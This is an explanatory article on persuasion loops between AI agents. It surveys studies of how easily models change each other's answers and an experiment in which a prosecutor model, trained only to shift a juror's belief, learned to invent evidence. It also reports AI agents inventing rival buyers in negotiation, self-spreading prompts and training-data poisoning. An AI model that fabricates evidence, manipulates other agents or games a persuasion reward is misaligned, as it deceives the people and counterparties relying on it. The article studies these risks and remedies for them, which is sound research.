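# Automated persuasion loops among AI agents

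## What is an automated persuasion loop, and when is it recursive?

An automated persuasion loop is a cycle in which software sends messages meant to change a target's beliefs or choices, observes the response, and adjusts its next messages to it. The software is usually a large language model. Increasingly the target is too, because companies now let AI systems negotiate, buy and write code alongside other AI systems. The loop can run without a person reading any of the messages, which raises the question of whether manipulation in one round could cause further manipulation in the next.

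A supplier's sales agent and a retailer's purchasing agent might exchange offers all night. The sales agent asks for $14 a unit, and the purchasing agent refuses. The sales agent then mentions another interested customer, gets a better counter-offer, and writes in its notes that mentioning the customer helped. Within hours it mentions another customer in every negotiation, whether or not one exists. The purchasing agent has noted that prices fall when it calls its budget final, so it now says this every time. By the time staff arrive in the morning, the agents have agreed on a stack of orders, and nobody has read either agent's notes.

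The overnight market is fictional, but most of its parts exist. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) names Walmart as a user of automated negotiation systems that conclude binding contracts, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) mentions a single international competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. The closest real example is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees a Claude agent each and let the agents trade the employees' belongings. The agents haggled in ordinary language and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human stepped in once trading had begun. No training took place, though, so the underlying models did not change between deals.

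### The terms

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using memory, tools or messages to others. The persuader is the agent that tries to change a belief or choice, and the target is the agent or person who holds that belief or makes that choice. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "sender" and "receiver" for these roles, and *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) uses "persuadee" for the target.

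*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence that shapes a belief or action and that the target could, at least in theory, resist. This covers both an honest argument and a con. Manipulation is influence that works through falsehood, pressure or exploited weakness rather than reasons and evidence.

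"Belief" is the awkward term. Whether a language model believes anything is an open question, and experimenters mostly sidestep it with a belief probe: a fixed question that they put to the model again and again, to see whether the answer moves. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) uses a multiple-choice question about a policy statement, with seven options ranging from against to for. The experimenters read off the probability *p*ₖ that the model assigns to each option *k* and take a weighted average:

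$$b = \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k \cdot \frac{k-1}{6}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. A model that splits its probability evenly between options five and six scores 0.75. The belief shift is the change in this score between the start and end of an exchange. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) uses a less sensitive measure, a yes/no question, and counts a shift only when the answer flips, so a model could move far toward "no" without a shift being counted. In both cases, "belief" means the measured result. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) similarly warn that words like "lying" and "believing" are metaphors in their study of bargaining agents and don't attribute real intentions to the models.

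### The loop, written out

Let θ (theta) stand for the persuader's settings, meaning everything that determines what it writes: its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), its instructions, and any notes it keeps. Let φ (phi) stand for the same things in the target. In round *t* the persuader sends a message *m*, the target gives a response *r*, and some procedure *U* revises the persuader's settings in light of both:

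$$m_t \sim P(\theta_t), \qquad r_t \sim R(\phi_t, m_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, m_t, r_t)$$

(The tilde is there because models produce text partly by chance, so the same settings can give different messages.) If φ never changes, the loop is one-sided. If the target learns as well, there is another update to write down, and the loop is mutual:

$$\phi_{t+1} = V(\phi_t, m_t, r_t)$$

*U* needs a score to tell a good message from a bad one. Wei and colleagues score by belief shift. Their persuader plays the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and another model plays a juror and reports its probability of conviction, μ, after each of three exchanges. The score for a trial is μ₃ − μ₀, the final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Moving a juror from 0.1 to 0.7 adds 0.6 to the score, whether the prosecutor relied on the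 evidence in the file or made some up. Training on this score led the prosecutor to make up more evidence.

Reinforcement learning turned those scores into new settings. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model then tries again, and the process can continue without anyone showing it a good answer or knowing what one would look like.

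The Old Bailey loop is one-sided, since the juror model's weights stay the same throughout. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried both one-sided and two-sided training in a game where a buyer and a seller, each with a price limit, haggle over an item such as a kilogram of rice. Each agent's reward is its share of the gap between the two limits. If the seller would accept as little as $1 and the buyer would pay up to $2, a deal at $1.20 gives the buyer 0.8 and the seller 0.2. In some runs the researchers trained only the buyer, or only the seller, against a fixed opponent. In others one set of weights played both roles (self-play), so every update to the seller also changed the buyer it would face next. A persuader that finds a weak spot in a fixed target can keep using it, but if the target adapts, the same trick may stop working, or both sides may escalate.

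### Three speeds of adaptation

How fast θ changes depends on which part of it changes. Within a conversation, the weights are fixed and only the transcript grows, but the persuader can still drop an argument that failed and try another. El-Sayed and colleagues list this real-time adjustment as one reason conversational AI carries a different risk from older persuasive media. The persuader loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless it has a memory to write to. The bargaining agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* have no such memory, so without training they carry nothing over from one negotiation to the next.

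Adaptation across messages means testing variants and keeping the best. The sales agent's notes are a simple example. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this systematically. A language model rewrote a pool of candidate prompts, and the experimenters scored each prompt by how well its idea spread to other agents, then used the scores to guide the next generation of rewrites. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) applies the same mutate-and-select method to debate strategies under two different rewards, one for convincing the judge regardless of the facts and one for helping the judge reach the right answer. The method can therefore serve different goals. Because it doesn't change the model's weights, anyone who can send prompts to a model and count the results can use it.

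Retraining changes a model's weights, so every copy of the retrained model carries the change. The Old Bailey and rice-haggling experiments both use retraining. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) does too, training models on preferences between responses until they could pick the psychological strategy that suited the context. Retraining is the slowest of the three, but it can still be quick. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study, a full run took at most a day on eight processors, with each training step covering 1,024 negotiations (64 scenarios with 16 attempts at each).

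Given these speeds, whether a loop is one-sided or mutual depends on the timescale. Any conversation is mutual on the shortest timescale, because both parties' transcripts grow with every message. The Old Bailey juror shifts its position during a trial but starts the next one with its original doubts.

### What makes a loop recursive

A loop is recursive when its results become the input to further persuasion. This can happen in at least three ways, which differ enough that evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

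One form of recursion is mutual adaptation. When a sales agent improves its pitch, the purchasing agent adapts to it, and the sales agent then has to adapt to the purchasing agent's new behavior. Self-play training is the laboratory version of this process.

A loop can also be recursive because persuaded agents go on to persuade others. *Belief Cascades* placed agents in small social networks and told only one or two of them to persuade. Other agents reposted or reworded what they had read, and the paper reports a controlled association between exposure to these relayed messages and small but measurable movement on the probe. It does not claim more than an association because nobody randomised who saw what. Papadopoulos and colleagues study the extreme case, an idea that induces each agent that adopts it to pass it on. They distinguish this from earlier self-spreading prompts, which spread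 because a shared memory stored incoming text word for word, without any agent having to adopt it. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. A brief warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. This kind of recursion does not require the persuader to improve, so θ can stay frozen.

The slowest route is through training data. Persuasive text goes onto the web, developers collect web text to train later models, and those models pick up the slant. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied text planted in public comment sections and estimated that about 0.13% of attempts on crawled pages, a small fraction of a very large number, would survive collection and filtering. When they trained models on planted text favouring one company over a rival, the models leaned toward the favoured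 company, but ordinary fine-tuning afterwards weakened the effect, especially in the larger models. The largest had 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

There is little evidence that anyone has done this successfully in the wild. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit of four chatbots in April 2025, found that 5% of 416 answers repeated Kremlin-linked claims, and attributed most of those to topics on which little reliable material existed. The audit was small and the chatbots could search the web, so it is weak evidence of what the models had learned in training. A slanted model also closes the loop only if it then persuades somebody, and Graf's experiment did not test that step.

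### Human pacing

Human pacing is the limit on a campaign's speed when people have to write, review or approve its steps. A sales drive or an influence operation used to need somebody to pick the audience, write the copy, get it approved, send it, read the replies, work out what had worked and write the next version, and each step added a delay. If one manager spends five minutes approving each message, the campaign can send at most twelve messages an hour, however quickly a model drafts them.

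In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe such operations as held back by "cost, cadence, and iteration limits". Their example is the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. This finding is about reach, so it only loosely supports the point about cadence. They project that AI swarms (coordinated groups of AI-run accounts with lasting identities and a shared goal) will run millions of small message tests and spread the winning variants at machine speed.

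Taking people out of the cycle removes delay, but it also removes the people who could refuse to write or approve a false claim. El-Sayed and colleagues give the lack of human review as a reason for caution about persuasive AI in general. Complaints from the losing side may not replace that check. In Project Deal, people whose agent was a weaker model got measurably worse prices but did not notice, according to Anthropic's survey.

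An automated loop still has to wait when its target is human, because people read and reply at their own pace. A persuader can talk to thousands of people in parallel, but it cannot make any one of them reply faster. A model target, by contrast, answers in seconds. Bozdag and colleagues built their testing framework around models persuading each other because studies with human annotators are slow and expensive. Anyone tuning a persuader has the same reason to use model targets, even if the persuader is ultimately meant for people. In all of these experiments, a person still chose the goal and started the run, but nobody set the pace afterwards.

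### Persuasion or manipulation, when the target is a model

El-Sayed and colleagues draw the standard distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the target's decision-making. They concede that this distinction is "hard to sustain in practice" even between humans. A fitness coach, for example, may cite good research on exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. El-Sayed and colleagues put threats in a separate category, coercion, whereas Wei and colleagues group coercive and distorting tactics together as misaligned.

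The definition is harder to apply when the target is a model, because it relies on human psychology. Psychologists can name shortcuts that people take, such as weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, so they can say when a message exploits one. If a language model changes its answer after reading the same confident claim four times, the message may have exploited a weakness, or the model may have responded reasonably to what looked like testimony. Human intuition is a poor guide here. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models' judgements of how persuasive a message is differ significantly from people's. Wei and colleagues class lines such as "I urge you to update your belief" as belief coercion. Most people would be unmoved by that sentence, yet belief coercion was among the tactics most closely associated with belief shift in the juror model.

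Experimenters avoid some of this by checking the message against known facts rather than assessing the target's psychology. Wei and colleagues give the prosecutor a closed list of evidence and count any evidentiary claim with no basis in the list as a fabrication. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the model that grades honesty is given both price limits, so it can compare a seller's claim that $1.95 is a fair price with the seller's floor of $1.29. Its scale includes a grade for statements that are technically true but misleading. These checks work well for falsehoods, but they would miss a true phrase that persuades a model for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

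## How easily does one AI agent change another's answers?

An ordinary language model can often talk another model out of a correct answer in one or two messages. In experiments on models from 2023 to 2025, misleading messages overturned between about a tenth and nearly all of a target model's correct answers, depending on the model and the subject.

Nobody had trained these persuaders to persuade, and no model's weights changed during the studies. The evidence therefore covers one step of a persuasion loop, the target's response to a message. In two of the studies, the researchers prepared every message in advance, so the target's replies could not affect later messages.

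### Correct answers under pressure

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023 and 2024. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style test of professional knowledge, and SALAD-Bench, a safety test. When a model answered correctly, the researchers sent it three messages arguing for a plausible wrong answer, using tactics such as citing evidence, invoking an authority or appealing to fear. After each message they asked the question again, but left this check out of the conversation record so that it would not influence later turns.

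GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, answered 55.85% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly at first and 27.32% after three misleading messages. The paper's headline result presents the 27.32% as the share of cases in which GPT-4o kept its correct stance, but that figure is its accuracy over all the questions, including those it got wrong before any persuasion began. GPT-4o lost 51.08% of its initially correct answers, which is still a bad result. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, lost 96.65% of its own.

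Safety questions were harder to shift. GPT-4o lost only 12.47% of its correct answers there, though Llama 3.1 8B still lost 94.16%.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* tests six models from 2024 on yes/no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech, with up to four persuasive turns. The researchers kept only the 1,236 questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, to avoid counting chance changes in answers as persuasion. They defined robustness as 100 minus the percentage of answers that had gone from right to wrong by the fourth turn. GPT-4o-mini averaged 71.7% across the three subjects and Llama 3.2 3B averaged 3.5%. Robustness was lowest overall on medical research, where even GPT-4o-mini scored only 42.9%.

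Models often changed their answers early in the conversation rather than gradually. For Llama 3.2 3B, 82.5% of the changes came right after the first message. Tan and colleagues also found that the first message did the most harm, although weaker models kept getting worse afterwards.

A model's size does not reliably predict how easily it is persuaded. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision tools, cites earlier work to say that larger models are harder to persuade. Yet in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 averaged 49.3% robustness and the 72-billion version 32.5%. The Llama models showed the opposite pattern, with 21.7% for the 70-billion version and 3.5% for the smallest. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that training matters more than size and that heavier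 alignment training may make a larger model more agreeable.

### When the persuader can answer back

A live persuader can respond to objections. Bozdag and colleagues ran conversations of several turns between pairs of models and compared the target's stated agreement with a claim before and after. Their score divides the change by the room the target had to move. On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), with *E*₀ the rating before and *E* the rating after, a move toward the claim scores:

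$$\text{NC} = \frac{E - E_0}{5 - E_0}$$

A target that goes from 4 to 5 scores 1, the maximum, while one that goes from 1 to 3 scores only 0.5 despite moving twice as far. Moves away from the claim get a negative score, scaled by how far the target could have fallen from *E*₀. This scaling makes targets with different starting points comparable, but a high score can come from a small change in a target that already mostly agreed.

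GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both 2024 models, persuaded about equally well, and both outperformed Claude 3 Haiku by 30%. They differed much more as targets, with GPT-4o over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Llama. This figure only compares the two models, so it doesn't show how often either changed its answer. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that susceptibility varied far more between models than persuasive skill did. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their chosen action in almost half of that paper's morally ambiguous scenarios, but persuasion mostly failed when the right choice was clear.

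The longest conversations are in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which paired models from different developers for ten rounds of debate on 30 safety queries and 30 moral dilemmas, and repeated everything three times. GPT-5 gave different answers to 54.7% of the either/or questions after debating. Its agreement ratings, on a separate scale from 0 to 100, moved by an average of 29.2 points. When the other model did all the persuading and relied on relevant facts, the share of changed answers rose to 72.7%.

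Other 2025 models moved less in the debates. DeepSeek V3.1 changed 44.4% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% and GPT-OSS-120B changed 24.4%.

Comparing these numbers with GPT-4o's 51% doesn't show that GPT-5 is just as easy to mislead. Exam questions have an answer key, but a model that changes its answer to a moral dilemma after ten rounds of argument isn't clearly wrong to do so. The researchers also picked safety queries on which one model complied and the other refused, so these cases were contested from the start.

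### Does reasoning help the persuader or the target?

Many recent models can write out lengthy reasoning, usually called "thinking", before they answer. In *Reasoning or Rambling*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 against one another, three of them with thinking both on and off. Each target model read a single message. The researchers took factual questions from MMLU, an older exam-style test, and counted only those the target had answered correctly before reading the message. They also used opinion claims, on which the targets were generally easier to persuade.

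They conclude that reasoning makes a model both more persuasive and harder to persuade. The evidence supports the second claim fairly well. On the factual questions, targets with thinking switched on adopted the wrong answer less often than the same models without it. The average difference was 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its finished argument, and 10.4 points when it also sent its thinking. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step also helped slightly.

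The average gain of 21 points appeared when the target could read the persuader's thinking along with its argument. When the persuader kept its thinking private, the effect was −8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. Many deployed systems hide their raw thinking, so the figures for private thinking are probably the better guide to how an agent's reasoning would affect other agents.

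To find out why visible thinking worked so well, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with other text. They tested one pair of small models, with Hunyuan-7B as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B as the target.

| Sent along with the argument | Targets' answers that changed to the wrong option |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
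| Random word fragments of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding did nearly as well as reasoning, and repeating the conclusion did better. In a follow-up, stating the conclusion once, surrounded by padding, reached about 73%. Most of the benefit of "reasoning" in this pair therefore came from length and assertion. Content also mattered, because another model's thinking pushed the rate below the baseline, presumably when it clashed with the argument beside it.

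A fact-checker would find nothing false in a block of padding, but a training signal that rewards only changed answers would reward the padding about as much as it rewards an argument. It is unclear whether larger targets have the same weakness, since the substitution test used only this pair.

### Passing an argument down a chain

Zhao and colleagues also tested persuasion through an intermediary. Model A tried to persuade B, and B then tried to persuade C of whatever answer B now held. In one chain on factual questions, Qwen3-32B changed Hunyuan-7B's answer 54.2% of the time when it argued directly. With Llama 3 8B in the middle, the rate fell to 19.6%.

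The researchers attribute the drop to B's failure to rebuild a convincing argument. It could also occur because A fails to persuade B, who then argues for something else. The 19.6% figure covers the whole chain, so it combines both kinds of failure.

On opinion claims, some chains did slightly better than direct persuasion. In one example, the result rose from 63.9% with direct persuasion to 65.5% with a chain that had Hunyuan-7B at both ends and Llama 3 8B in the middle. The researchers suggest that the middle model's rewording suited the final target. A 1.6-point difference is weak evidence that chains amplify persuasion, but it does show that an extra link need not weaken an argument.

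B had instructions to persuade in these chains, so it was not simply relaying messages. The experiment measures whether an argument survives retelling, but does not test whether an agent would retell it unprompted.

### Persuaders from 2026

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published persuasion tests on fifteen models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These 2026 models served only as persuaders. Tests that needed a target used GPT-4.1-mini, from April 2025.

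In one test, the persuader is instructed to write a paragraph supporting a false factual claim, and GPT-4.1-mini then answers a question about the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs. When GPT-5.6 Sol did support the claim, GPT-4.1-mini gave the false answer 91% of the time. The median across persuaders was 63%, which is still high for a single paragraph. The claims GPT-5.6 Sol agreed to support may have been easier to defend, so the 91% could overstate its skill.

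A model's rank as a persuader depended heavily on the test. Across the eight tests with stable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25 (1 would mean identical rankings), and among the five most capable models it was 0.00. Refusals partly explain these differences. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion but in the bottom two on all three stable tests of manipulation, partly because it declined to take part. A separate problem is that the test adapted from Bozdag and colleagues' framework ranked models in nearly the same order as their general ability, with a correlation of 0.90.

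A low score for manipulation can therefore mean that the model is unwilling to manipulate, and training or a different prompt might change that. These results also don't show how easily Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-5.6 Sol would change their own answers. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two tests with a second target, Claude Haiku 4.5, but it is also a small 2025 model.

### Has the belief changed, or only the answer?

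Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia, reads three messages insisting that it is Sydney, and then answers "Sydney". The experimenters would record the same changed answer whether the model now considers Sydney more likely, is deferring to whoever spoke last, or is playing the part of a discussion participant who eventually changes their mind.

One way to detect deference is to test whether a model accepts falsehoods as readily as corrections. Tan and colleagues sent models corrections when their first answers were wrong and falsehoods when they were right. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 98.74% of the corrections and 96.65% of the falsehoods, so it agreed with almost anything. GPT-4o accepted 85.32% of the corrections and 51.08% of the falsehoods, which looks more like judgement. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model is probably less sure of the answers it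 got wrong, and those would be easier to change whatever the message contained.

Tan and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the argument and stating the wrong answer three times. Across both subjects, this flipped 76.02% of the open models' correct answers, and no persuasive appeal did better. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, repetition alone flipped 32.21%, and adding evidence raised that to 40.93%. The stronger models did respond to content, but most of the effect occurred without it. The padding results support the same conclusion.

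Geng and colleagues had models read political books, with no persuader involved, and then tested whether removing the sentences most relevant to each survey question made a difference. On a subset of ten questions, Grok 4 changed its answer 90% of the time after reading the conservative texts, and the rate stayed the same when the 200 most relevant sentences were removed. For the progressive texts, the rate fell from 70% to 53.4%. If Grok 4 had been updating on specific evidence, both rates should have dropped. However, the method removed the sentences closest in meaning to each question, so it may have left important evidence in place.

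The effect of role-play is harder to isolate. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* reports that instructions describing the target as having low self-esteem cut GPT-4o-mini's robustness by an average of 19.2 points. The facts and arguments had not changed, so at least some of the extra flips seem to come from the model acting the character it was given. The instruction had little effect on several other models. The factual prompt in Zhao and colleagues' study also casts the target in a role, as one of several participants in an experiment who answers after the others have spoken. Comparing results with and without such framing would show how much of the effect comes from role-play.

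Graded measures, such as confidence ratings, can show a model's estimate changing before its answer flips. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, models' confidence in the answers that eventually flipped started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fell with each round. But asking for the rating lowered robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Reading the model's answer probabilities avoids this problem, but a deferential model's probabilities would also shift.

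Geng and colleagues also tested whether debates changed models' actions, using tasks in which the choice of action implied a position, such as which kind of utensils to order. After the debates, GPT-5's actions changed in 40.6% of cases, less often than its stated answers. Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed in 40.0% of cases, compared with 24.9% for its stated answers, so a probe of stated beliefs can miss changes in what an agent does. The action test still can't rule out deference, because the model chooses with the whole debate in its context.

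Since the weights stay fixed, all these changes end with the conversation unless the target has kept notes. Geng and colleagues measured the shifts right after each exchange. They say it is still an open question how long the shifts last and whether a later conversation would undo them.

Whether an agent was convinced or merely deferred matters once a third agent joins in. An agent that has revised its estimate should need new evidence to change back, but one that defers will also agree with the next speaker. If deference explains most of the changed answers, a persuader would have to keep talking to maintain agreement. The distinction may not matter for a single transaction, since a purchasing agent signs the same bad order either way.

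## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for changing another model's beliefs?

The model learns whatever persuades the target it trains against. In the most detailed experiment so far, a model rewarded for persuading a juror learned to make up evidence. In another experiment, the target's instructions made it more stubborn under pressure, and the persuader learned to open with questions.

These experiments retrain the persuader on its own results, unlike the exam-question and debate studies. The target's weights stay frozen in every case, so the experiments cover only the persuader's half of a mutual loop.

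### The prosecutor and the juror

Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutor on 1,121 Old Bailey cases from 1674 to 1913 and kept another 100 for testing. Each case comes with a numbered list of evidence that only the prosecutor can see. The prosecutor is a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and the juror is a newer Qwen model with 35 billion.

The prosecutor writes an argument of about 500 words in each of a trial's three turns. Its reward is the juror's belief shift over the trial, μ₃ − μ₀, plus the small formatting bonus. This outcome-only reward is the same for a given shift whatever method the prosecutor uses, and whether the defendant is innocent or guilty.

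The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), takes several attempts at the same task and compares each one with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Attempts with a positive *A* become more likely and attempts with a negative *A* become less likely. Suppose three attempts at a case each move the juror by 0.3, and a fourth, which mentions an invented witness, moves it by 0.7. The update makes the fourth attempt more likely, including the invented witness. Nobody has to suggest inventing a witness, but the model has to try it at least once before training can reinforce it. The untrained prosecutor already made up about one claim per trial, so there were many invented claims to reinforce.

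Wei and colleagues used two versions of the juror, a neutral one whose belief in guilt starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one whose belief starts at 0.1. Against the stubborn juror, 100 training steps raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86 and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 0.37 to 0.86. An average shift of 0.86, out of a possible 0.9, means the trained prosecutors left this juror about 96% sure of guilt on average.

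By then the prosecutor was making up more than six claims per trial. It made up at least one claim in nearly every trial against the stubborn juror, while the prosecutor trained against the neutral juror did so in 73% of trials.

In one case, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were charged with stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained 4-billion-parameter model described a handwritten note that does not appear in the evidence, and argued that a written confession was legally sufficient to convict. It also cited surveillance video from a pub, although the trial took place no later than 1913, before such video existed. It claimed that only Gutteridge could get into the room where the bag was found, although, according to the evidence, the key was on the outside of the door. It then told the juror that the probability of guilt was now over 90%.

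### How reliable is the count?

The same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that played the juror also checked each trial for 42 persuasion strategies. The researchers class 11 of these as misaligned because they distort the facts or coerce the juror. The average number of different misaligned strategies per trial rose by more than 25% with training.

The count of made-up claims is fairly conservative because it includes only specific, checkable inventions, such as a named person, a document or a date, and leaves out exaggerations and unjustified conclusions. The list of 31 "aligned" strategies is more generous. It includes time pressure, claims of scarcity and appeals to guilt or fear, which many people would call manipulative.

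Computer science PhD students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 trials and agreed with 95% of them. The trials came from four models, two with no training and two trained with a penalty for misaligned strategies. The check therefore did not cover the prosecutors that fabricated the most evidence, those trained on the outcome-only reward.

The habit carried over to two tasks that were not part of the training. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. Both sizes of prosecutor invented substantially more in these settings after their Old Bailey training, and the 8-billion-parameter model's count more than doubled.

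To see which strategies moved the stubborn juror, Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 trials from untrained prosecutors working under various instructions. Some cases are easier to win than others, and some instructions produce better arguments, so a raw correlation would be misleading. The researchers first subtracted both effects from the juror's final belief *y* and from the indicator *x* for each strategy:

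$$r_k^{\text{adj}} = \text{Corr}(\tilde{x}_{i,k},\, \tilde{y}_i), \qquad \tilde{y}_i = y_i - \alpha_{c(i)} - \beta_{g(i)}$$

Here α is the average effect of the instructions and the model, and β is the effect of the case. Misrepresentation, false information and belief coercion (telling the juror what to conclude) had some of the strongest positive correlations, but logical appeals and anchoring had positive correlations too. So honest methods that worked were available, but the reward did not favour them. The researchers suggest that training settles on whichever effective behaviour is easiest to find. These correlations don't prove that any one strategy changed the juror's mind.

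Larger models might behave differently. A 14-billion-parameter prosecutor showed a similar pattern, but the researchers trained nothing larger. They also point to Claude Opus 5, which used misaligned strategies to get better prices from suppliers in Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business, but that test involved no persuasion training.

### Why did the stubborn juror draw more invention?

The paper doesn't test why, but the juror's instructions suggest a reason. The stubborn juror requires "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence" and heavily discounts rhetoric. A prosecutor with little evidence can't meet that standard honestly, but it can fabricate evidence, such as a note in the defendant's handwriting.

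Both jurors are also told that any evidence the prosecutor reveals "is always true". This fits Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which the sender chooses what information to reveal but cannot fake it. In the experiment, however, the prosecutor could fake evidence. It was asked to be honest, but its reward didn't depend on whether it was.

A juror that trusts this assurance should believe in the handwritten note, though believing in the surveillance video is harder to excuse. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the persuader, which used a loophole when rewarded for doing so, than about the gullibility of targets. A purchasing agent would not normally be guaranteed that suppliers tell the truth, but the same loophole exists if it treats product sheets as reliable.

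Another, simpler explanation may be that the neutral juror starts at 0.5, so genuine evidence might take it most of the way to certainty and leave less for invented claims to add. Repeating the training with a juror that can see the evidence list would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Lies or mistakes?

A model that invents a note could be lying, or it could have lost track of what was in the file. Wei and colleagues collected 100 made-up claims from each of three points in training (the start, step 50 and step 100) and asked the prosecutor models whether each claim was true.

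The model is asked in two ways whether a statement is true. In the direct version, it sees the case and the evidence and judges a statement about them. In one example, from the trial of Francis Smith, who was indicted in 1804 for killing Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, the statement is that nobody reported a phantom that night. In the other version, the model is the prosecutor and sees the trial up to the moment before it made the claim. The judge then interrupts with the same question, which the model has to answer truthfully.

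Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, but when given the same set of claims, models with more training accepted more of them as true. All the models were worse at recognising false claims in the middle of a trial than when asked directly.

The researchers conclude that some of the fabrication is error and some is deception. The case for error is weaker because the answers may not be sincere. A prosecutor trained for 100 steps to win trials may vouch for its evidence when a judge questions it, even if it knows the evidence is false, and this would look the same as an honest mistake. The direct version is less open to this objection because the model has no role to protect.

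### What reduced the fabrication?

Wei and colleagues tried three kinds of remedy, all against the stubborn juror.

The mildest intervention was to list all 42 strategies in the prosecutor's instructions and forbid the 11 misaligned ones. Before any persuasion training, this lowered the number of misaligned strategies per trial by 6.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

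Adding clean examples helped more. The researchers fine-tuned each prosecutor on 614 trials in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. The reductions were 19.2% and 27.2% when the examples came from the prosecutor's own base model, and 45.1% and 16.4% when they came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

Most of this improvement faded after outcome-only training began. The models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others, but misaligned strategies quickly returned. In some trials, the prosecutor's reasoning correctly identified which strategies were forbidden, but its argument still used them.

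Changing the reward worked better. The new version subtracts 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the auditor finds:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\, r_f - 0.3 \sum_k x_k$$

where *r*_f is the formatting score and *x*ₖ is 1 if strategy *k* appears in the trial and 0 if not. A prosecutor that moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.96 with three misaligned strategies now scores 0.86 − 0.90 = −0.04, before the formatting bonus. An honest prosecutor that moves the juror by just 0.1 does better.

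After 200 steps, the results were as follows:

| Prosecutor | Preparation before training | Misaligned strategies | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Instructions only | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| 8 billion | Instructions only | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| 4 billion | Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini examples | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| 8 billion | Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini examples | −60.5% | +48.5% |

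Without the penalty, training had raised the belief shift by about 76% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 132% for the 8-billion-parameter one, though with different instructions. Honesty therefore came with a large loss of persuasive power, at least in this courtroom. The models given both the examples and the penalty reached about the same balance of persuasion and good conduct as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

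Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercive strategies. Strategies that distort the facts, such as giving false information, were harder to remove. This may be partly because *x*ₖ is the same whether the prosecutor makes up one claim or six, so cutting the number from six to one doesn't reduce the penalty.

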